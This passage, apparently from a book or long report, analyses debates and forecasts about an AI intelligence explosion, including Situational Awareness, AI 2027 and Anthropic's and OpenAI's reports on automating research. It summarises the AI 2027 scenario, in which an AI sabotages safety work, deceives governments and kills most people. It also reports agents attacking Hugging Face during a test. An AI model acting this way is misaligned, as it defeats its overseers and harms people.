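Signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The definition of superintelligence also varied between documents. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later copy of the launch announcement, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The preamble in a copy of the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed all humans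 at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

At the launch, the institute also cited a poll in which 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts undecided respondents as opponents.

All three appeals that collected signatures left out the intelligence explosion. This probably helped them attract signatories, since a bishop or a retired admiral can object to machines that outsmart people without having a view on the returns to software research. But the appeals differed in their demands, their timing and the fame of their first signatories, so nobody can say how many signatures the omission added. Yudkowsky's article implied an explosion and was discussed as widely as any of the appeals, though mainly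 for its passage on airstrikes.

Leaving out the intelligence explosion also weakened the 2025 statement, which would prohibit superintelligence but doesn't specify at what point on the way to it developers must stop. If Good was right, the time to intervene is when AI systems start to do most of the research on their successors, because a prohibition is useless once a superintelligence exists. If progress is slow, officials can watch for the threshold and act as it approaches.

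### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The first source in the pause letter's first footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two others on the harms of large language models. Two days after the letter appeared, the four published a reply through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru had founded after Google forced her out. They objected that the letter cited their paper to support a claim about machines with "human-competitive intelligence", when the paper had warned against such exaggeration. AI was already doing harm, they wrote, through exploited workers, data taken without permission, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They attributed these harms to choices made by people in those companies, whom regulators could hold responsible. The four did agree with some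 of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic images and text.

In June 2023 The Atlantic published "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", Matteo Wong's response to the one-sentence statement. Wong argued that executives' warnings of an apocalypse drew attention away from the damage their products had already done and made those products sound immensely powerful. The accusation was plausible because the company heads who signed the statement had asked for attention to a future danger without accepting any restriction on current sales.

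Bristow and colleagues collected wider complaints from critics, who thought that people worried about extinction attracted money and official attention because they were better organised, recruited more students and placed more sympathisers in influential posts. Some critics added that the rich worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. Those worried about extinction disputed that they were better funded, and compared work on bias alone to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Yet both groups supported many of the same regulations.

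Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

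They found little support for either premise:

- Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does.
- Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played dangers down.
- Companies still respond to present scandals. Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.
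- Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

Attention to one danger can increase attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased, though they acknowledge that some distraction is possible.

Their analysis is useful, but one of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, and their conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Interest in present harms rose, but it might have risen faster without the talk of extinction. Newsom's veto is also ambiguous, because Californian legislators had spent months on the bill before he rejected it.

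Sceptics dismiss the danger of superintelligence by arguing that humanity will pass several points at which it can stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker said of a malevolent doomsday computer, "don't build one". The Future of Life Institute and MIRI were asking for the same thing, but they disagreed with the sceptics about whether companies would stop without a law to make them.

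Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Their three preregistered survey experiments, published in PNAS in 2025, had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

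If the three experiments were equal in size, each had 3,600 people, or roughly a thousand for each kind of headline. With groups of that size, a single experiment could easily miss a fall of less than about six percentage points in the share of people worried about a problem such as bias. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large distraction effect and weaker evidence against a small one. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than following the news for years.

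The bigger limitation is that the critics worried mainly about money and political agendas, which survey respondents do not control. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, all of it on algorithmic discrimination. After a campaign about extinction, it raises its budget to $14 million and gives $6 million of that to research on superintelligence. Spending on discrimination has fallen by a fifth, to $8 million, although the public may be as worried about it as before. If the campaign had persuaded the foundation to spend $20 million, both causes could have gained. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would give the same result in either case.

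Settling that question would require tracking grants, hearings and laws over time and estimating what would have happened without the campaigns. The Bletchley summit shows how hard this is. Swoboda and colleagues consider its emphasis on extreme risks natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. Vice-President Kamala Harris, who was in London for the summit, challenged that emphasis. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous new models.

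## Situational Awareness and AI 2027

The campaigns of 2023 to 2025 mostly left the intelligence explosion out of their appeals and gave no dates. By contrast, two forecasts by former OpenAI employees, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and *AI 2027* (April 2025), argued that AI could take over AI research in about 2027 and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. Both addressed people who might influence governments, some of whom read them.

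### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19 and worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control machines more intelligent than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his claim that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. In June 2024 he published 165 pages on where AI was heading. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that they relied on "lots of speculation and projection", but found them a useful summary of what leading people in Silicon Valley were discussing.

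Aschenbrenner (2024) measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and reached an explosion in five steps:

1. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's language models went from roughly the ability of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
2. The computing power behind the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms were adding about as much again.
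3. If both trends continued, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and a second jump of the same size by 2027 could produce AI that does the work of an AI researcher.
4. Companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers, and soon to run them much faster than people think.
5. These researchers would make ten years of progress in algorithms within a year, which would take AI from human level to far beyond it.

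Chapter II of *Situational Awareness*, "From AGI to Superintelligence", covers the fifth step. It opens with Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine but ends the quotation before his condition that the machine be docile.

Comparing language models to schoolchildren is the loosest part of the argument. GPT-4 knew far more than any high-school student but failed at things a child can do, so it is hard to tell what another jump of "the same size" would bring. Aschenbrenner was more careful in the fifth step, where he expected a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress only tenfold. That would follow if each tenfold increase in effort raised the speed of research by about 47%, which is a plausible assumption.

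He also answered the familiar objection that machines are bad at physical work. An intelligence explosion would not require AI to repair pipes or run a biology laboratory, because AI researchers do their whole job on computers.

The 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Aschenbrenner called this probably the most important bottleneck, but argued that they could learn a lot from small experiments, predict many results without running anything, and avoid bugs that waste computing time. Colleagues at AI companies had told him that getting experiments right the first time would save between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the computation on most projects.

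Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury asked why, if more researchers would speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to the leading models. One explanation is that academics have few chips and don't know the companies' secrets, but their lack of chips also supports the view that chips matter more than researchers. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a tenfold acceleration is therefore possible but rests mainly on his judgement of how cleverly the machines would use their chips. He allowed that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, in which case he expected the tenfold acceleration by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

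### The Project

Aschenbrenner thought it "insane" to suppose that the American government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. *Situational Awareness* predicts in part IV, "The Project", that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies will more or less voluntarily merge their work into a government programme, and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He compared this with the Manhattan Project. Officials had been slow then too, and at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000. He also compared it with early 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks.

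Aschenbrenner gave several reasons why a company could not manage an intelligence explosion alone. China would steal its models, nobody had elected its chief executive, and it would have to make life-or-death decisions about safety while the situation changed every week. He also argued that the United States needed a comfortable lead over China so that it could slow down if a model looked dangerous. Most of these reasons depend on how fast the explosion is, and Aschenbrenner wrote that ordinary regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly.

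Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected to the 2027 date. It argued that if AGI is ten years away and not three, scientists have time to make it safer and governments have time to build trust, so nobody needs to take desperate measures to win a race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it dangerous to frame AGI as a national security issue. It drew on securitisation theory, which holds that something becomes a matter of national security when influential people succeed in presenting it as one. The essay also criticised Aschenbrenner for not properly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

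Aschenbrenner said that he was mainly describing what would happen, not recommending it. But a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) gives the classic example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and all withdraw their money. Similarly, an American official who expects China to race has a reason to race, and a Chinese official who reads about the American plans then has a reason to do the same. The rivalry began before Aschenbrenner's forecast, though, and the United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022.

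In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project could work, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream. The essay came before the recommendation, which fits that account but does not prove that the commission took the idea from him. In October 2026 the leading AI companies were still private, though the period he forecast for the project runs until 2028.

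In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach accuses Aschenbrenner of professing faith in the private sector and then demanding the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. The two positions are in tension, but "nationalisation" overstates what Aschenbrenner proposed. He wrote that the arrangement might look more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, a private company.

### The fund

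Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, alongside the essay. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year.

This gave him a financial interest in persuading people that AI would become enormously valuable. It also suggests that he meant what he wrote, because he would lose money and reputation if demand for AI collapsed. But the profits are weak evidence for the forecast. A fund that buys shares in companies supplying chips and electricity does well if the trend in the second of his five steps continues, and it could make its investors rich without the fifth step or any intelligence explosion.

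### OpenBrain and its agents

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how the race to AGI might go. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly (*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, The Star, 2025, reprinting a New York Times column). He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small charity funded by donations and grants. Its main work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), narrates the next few years as if they had already happened.

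Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had done research at MIRI, joined later that year, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked out the figures for chips and security. Scott Alexander, who had written the blog Slate Star Codex, volunteered to make the drafts more engaging. *Introducing AI 2027*, his post on Astral Codex Ten, also lists Jonas Vollmer of Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, as a team member. The team ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

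*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company some months ahead of its rivals, which concentrates on building AI that can do AI research:

| Date in the story | What happens | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps the staff write code | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
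| March 2027 | Agent-3 surpasses every human programmer | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher | 50 times |

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain in February 2027, which cuts the company's lead to a couple of months. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. Somebody leaks their memo to The New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

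AI 2027 has two endings. In the first, OpenBrain keeps going, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Robots build more robots, the American and Chinese AI systems strike a deal that fools both governments, and in 2030 the systems kill nearly everybody with a biological weapon. In the second, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and people keep control.

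The team thought the first ending more likely but worried that publishing it alone would look overconfident. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, Lifland recalled that they had tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but could not make the politics believable. The slowdown ending therefore relies on several pieces of luck, and *AI 2027* does not recommend it as a plan.

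### The research multiplier

The right-hand column of the table gives the team's "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 5, a company that uses AI makes as much progress in one month as it would have in five months without it. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take, so it is much smaller than the speedup in writing code.

The multiplier covers only algorithms, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of recent progress. The other half comes from more computing power, and the supply of chips does not grow any faster within the year. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster. A high multiplier also does not prevent diminishing returns. If human researchers would have run out of useful ideas after ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 would run out of them after about five weeks.

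Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used the multiplier to estimate how long the explosion would take once an AI had surpassed all human programmers. First they guessed how long people would need for each further step if they worked without AI and got no additional chips. Then they divided by the multiplier, which rises along the way:

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time people would need to reach the next milestone | Median date, if the first arrives in March 2027 |
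|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | probably about 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The step that would take people 19 years would last about nine months at a steady multiplier of 25. It lasts about four months because the multiplier climbs to 250 during the step.

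The timeline therefore depends heavily on the multipliers. If those for the last three milestones were a tenth as large, the last two steps would take about four and a half years instead of roughly half a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the figure of 25 partly from surveys of AI researchers, who had to imagine working with a system that does not yet exist. Their reasoning about the superhuman coder is easier to follow. It might write code a hundred times faster than people, but the company would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next, so research as a whole might go only five times faster.

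AI 2027 includes wide uncertainty ranges with its forecasts. Its 80% range for the step it estimates at 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million, and its 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The story itself gives only one date for superintelligence, December 2027.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The takeoff model assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used a separate model to estimate when it would arrive. Their simpler method used time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this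 length was doubling every four and a half months.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median estimate was six weeks of work and Lifland's was ten years. Both gave at least a 40% chance that the horizon's doublings would speed up, with each one taking 10% less time than the one before.

The effect of that assumption is easy to work out if one ignores the model's other adjustments, including any help that AI gives with the research:

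| Horizon needed | Doublings at a steady pace | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | end of 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years of work | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |
| Infinite | never | end of 2028 |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the formula given earlier puts the total at 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The accelerating version would therefore have AI doing ten years of work by the end of 2028, even if the best AI of March 2025 had been able to manage only tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second.

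titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected to this curve above all. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, found little justification for it, and also complained that a graph accompanying the story did not come from the model. Lifland and Jurkovic had given two reasons for the acceleration. Horizons had grown faster since 2024 than before, though on few data points, and for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two.

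An AI that can do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite horizon by definition, so the idea is less absurd than it sounds. The weakness is the 10% figure, which nobody measured and which largely determines the date. At 5%, the curve would reach infinity in late 2032.

Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and changed parts of the model, but still considered it the least bad model available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance of his critique but said he sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* called the critique phenomenal but argued that flawed models can still be useful. Its author had already found the curve suspicious and tried the simulation with the chance of accelerating growth set to almost zero. titotal mainly worried that people were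 making life decisions based on "shoddy toy models".

Titotal was mostly right on the technical points, and the team later found mistakes of its own. In December 2025 it replaced the graph and disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived, which made the model's median about nine months too early. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives some idea of the forecast without the disputed curve. It deliberately assumes no such acceleration and still puts 99% automation within ten years. It does not estimate how fast superintelligence would follow.

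### From a website to the Vice President

The New York Times published a column by Kevin Roose about *AI 2027* on the day it came out. Roose quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed it for about three hours on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which is widely followed in the industry. That summer 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, turned the scenario into a YouTube film that millions watched.

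In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read AI 2027. Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo the week before, asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The committee in AI 2027 faces the same question, and in the first ending it decides not to pause, as Vance feared might be necessary.

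Few forecasts of an intelligence explosion had reached an official as senior as Vance in such detail. But he did not say he believed AI 2027, and a politician who reads a scenario in which racing with China ends in extinction may mainly remember the rivalry with China.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Twelve days after *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world.

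"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work to benefit from them. Each stage has its own delays. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. A model that passes a law exam represents only partial progress through the first two stages. In medicine and transport, where mistakes kill people, regulators will further slow the last two.

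Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power. They argued that people became powerful mainly by using technology, and could use AI to strengthen their own control. They therefore wanted governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and opposed concentrating AI in a few hands to keep it from spreading, an approach close to the one Aschenbrenner favored.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well against forecasts that the whole economy will change in a year or two, but less well against the first half of *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain doesn't wait for anyone to adopt its products. The people who build the AI are also its most important users, and they can reorganise a research department in weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that research has its own slow parts, including experiments and contact with the outside world. The dispute would then be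 about bottlenecks again, which the comparison with electricity cannot settle.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed largely about whether strong AGI would arrive in the next few years.

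### The trouble with details

Critics, including Gary Marcus, complained that *AI 2027* read like a thriller and that readers would mistake vividness for evidence. Each detail makes a story easier to imagine but also makes it less likely to come true, just as each added assumption lowered the likelihood of the chain that Karnofsky criticised in 2012.

The team knew this. Lifland told AXRP that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, and that he recalled giving the particular goals that the AI has in the story perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. He also gave a good reason not to always choose the most likely event, which is that the resulting scenario would be far too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once over the story's five years is 84%.

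*AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go, which armies attempt because the exercise reveals problems they had overlooked. The comparison is a fair defence of writing scenarios, though a weaker one of putting a year in the title. A scenario's specific claims also make it possible to check later who was right.

### The title year and the authors' medians

None of the main authors thought the events of AI 2027 were more likely than not to happen by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when they began writing. It had moved later by publication, but rewriting the story to match would have taken a lot of work. The median date for the superhuman coder was 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic, and 2033 for three outside forecasters.

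The AI 2027 team defended the title on the grounds that 2027 was the most likely single year, which is compatible with a later median. For example, a forecaster might give the superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, then 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Most readers don't read a title this way, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the top of the page "to prevent misunderstandings".

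The next month, AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In January 2026 The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The three to five years was the difference between the two models. The forecasters' own estimates had also moved later, but by less, and they had started out later than the old model's. The team published a clarification the same month.

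In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier, after concluding that time horizons were now doubling about every four months. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but two changes in five months show how much these dates depend on the latest few measurements.

Early in 2026, the team also estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. If those ratios held from publication onwards, the superhuman coder dated March 2027 in the scenario would arrive in about March 2028 at the lower figure and in the autumn of 2027 at the higher one.

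That is a respectable result for a forecast that many readers had found ridiculous, although the team graded its own work. The result also covers only the easier half of the forecast. *AI 2027* explains that its predictions up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and that its uncertainty grows sharply afterwards, when AI starts to have major effects on the speed of research. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is therefore evidence that the team extrapolates trends well, but little evidence about whether a multiplier of 5 will become one of 250 within eight months.

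### A paper without a plot

Three weeks before *AI 2027*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Fin Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They also expected AI to take over research, but their paper has no characters or countdown. They did not predict a specific date, but saw "a serious chance" of AI far more intelligent than people within the coming decade.

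MacAskill and Moorhouse argued against the view that everything depends on whether people can control the machines. On that view, humanity either loses control for good or gets a superintelligence that solves its other problems. The two endings of *AI 2027* are close to these outcomes, although who would command an obedient AI is also a concern in the story. MacAskill and Moorhouse listed many other problems that an intelligence explosion would bring, which they called grand challenges. A small group might use AI to seize power, new weapons might spread, and people would have to decide who owns resources in space and whether digital minds have rights.

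People could leave some of these problems to a well-behaved superintelligence, but not all of them. Suppose a general can use an AI to overthrow his government two years before anyone has an AI wise enough to advise on constitutions. The advice would come too late, so laws against such a coup have to exist beforehand.

With this approach, most of the preparations make sense whether the explosion starts in 2027 or 2040, but the forecast is much harder to check. Nobody will be able to grade "a serious chance" at 65 or 75%, and MacAskill and Moorhouse have set no date that newspapers could report them changing.

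## AI companies' forecasts of their own acceleration

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by the time they published their forecasts, and Davidson had to estimate from public data how much AI might speed up AI research. In June 2025, AI companies began making similar forecasts, and a year later they started publishing internal records as evidence. These records were more direct evidence than any outside institute had ever had, but the companies were also selling the AI systems, and readers had to take most of the numbers on trust.

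Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had known about the idea of an intelligence explosion for years. Karnofsky, once the Singularity Institute's most thorough critic, commented on a draft of Anthropic's 2026 essay.

### From a gentle singularity to a slowdown

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns. Takeoff is usually defined as starting at human-level AI, which nobody had built, so Altman was using the word loosely. He described feedback loops in which AI helps researchers build better AI and robots, which then help build the infrastructure for the next generation. He added that life near superintelligence was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

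Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* took Altman's essay seriously but argued that he meant it to persuade as well as inform, starting with its title. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi thanked Altman for publishing his views, then accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine.

Anthropic took a different approach a year later. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. They defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. They said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. They described three possible futures:

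1. Progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement cannot come from more chips and data, or because chips and electricity run short.
2. AI does most of the development work, while people still choose the directions and judge the results.
3. AI systems build their successors, and the supply of computing power sets the pace.

They thought the second possibility was the most likely on current evidence and the first was unlikely, because none of their measurements had yet levelled off. They did not give a probability for the third.

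OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed on 6 September. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expected an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had set the deadlines for both systems the previous autumn, as The Information reported.

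Six days after OpenAI's post, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not call for it. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

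| Text | Tone | Intended reader | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Reassuring | The general public | Make AI safe, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Cautious, with many caveats | Policymakers, researchers and other AI companies | Build ways to verify a slowdown, so that the world has the option of one |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Technical, fairly confident | The public and officials | Require companies to track their progress towards self-improvement in public |
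| Amodei, September 2026 | Urgent | Governments and rival companies | Slow the growth of AI's abilities, starting with outside evaluators inside each company |

The requests grew stronger as the loop seemed closer, though OpenAI's is milder than Anthropic's. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and he hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on safety. He thought the 2023 campaign for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them.

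Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote about recursive self-improvement without using the phrase "intelligence explosion", but some of their employees did use it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI used the phrase when he signed the employees' letter that summer, and compared the explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

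### Eighty per cent of the code

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code, so it does not measure how much faster the company makes progress. If an engineer used to spend a fifth of her week writing code and Claude now writes all of it, she saves at most that fifth and works at most 1.25 times as fast.

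Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March it had polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected, with good reason, that the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed.

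Two of Anthropic's tests come closer to actual research. In one, Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warned readers not to expect the same gains in real training.

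In the other, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with computing costs of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

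The case for full automation is weakest on judgement about what to try next. To test this judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It rated Mythos Preview's choice better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November.

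These were moments when the researcher was already known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic's models beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one such moment in ten, a model with those two scores would choose better than they do at about a quarter of all moments. Such a model would be useful for a second opinion, but its scores would be a poor reason to let it make the decisions instead.

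### What "leads" means

On 17 September Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction under human supervision. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

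The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the level of AI contribution.

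Anthropic used a separate copy of its model to rate how much of the work the model was doing. Using a separate copy gives some protection, but the two could easily share the same idea of what counts as doing most of a task. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic planned to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key metrics.

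The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If Claude leads a task when it does more than two-thirds of the work, and its part in a quarter of all tasks rises from 60% to 70%, the share of tasks it leads goes from zero to 25%, although the amount of work it does has hardly changed. The rise is still evidence of progress, but a forecast of 100% within two years, made by extending the line from February to August, depends on where the threshold was set.

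### What 26% could do to the pace

Suppose that the 26% of the work that Claude leads now takes no time at all, and that everything else takes as long as before. A project of 100 days then takes 74, and

overall speed = 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times the old speed.

Thorstad described this bottleneck, which Favaro and Clark cite under its usual name, Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already encountered it when its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

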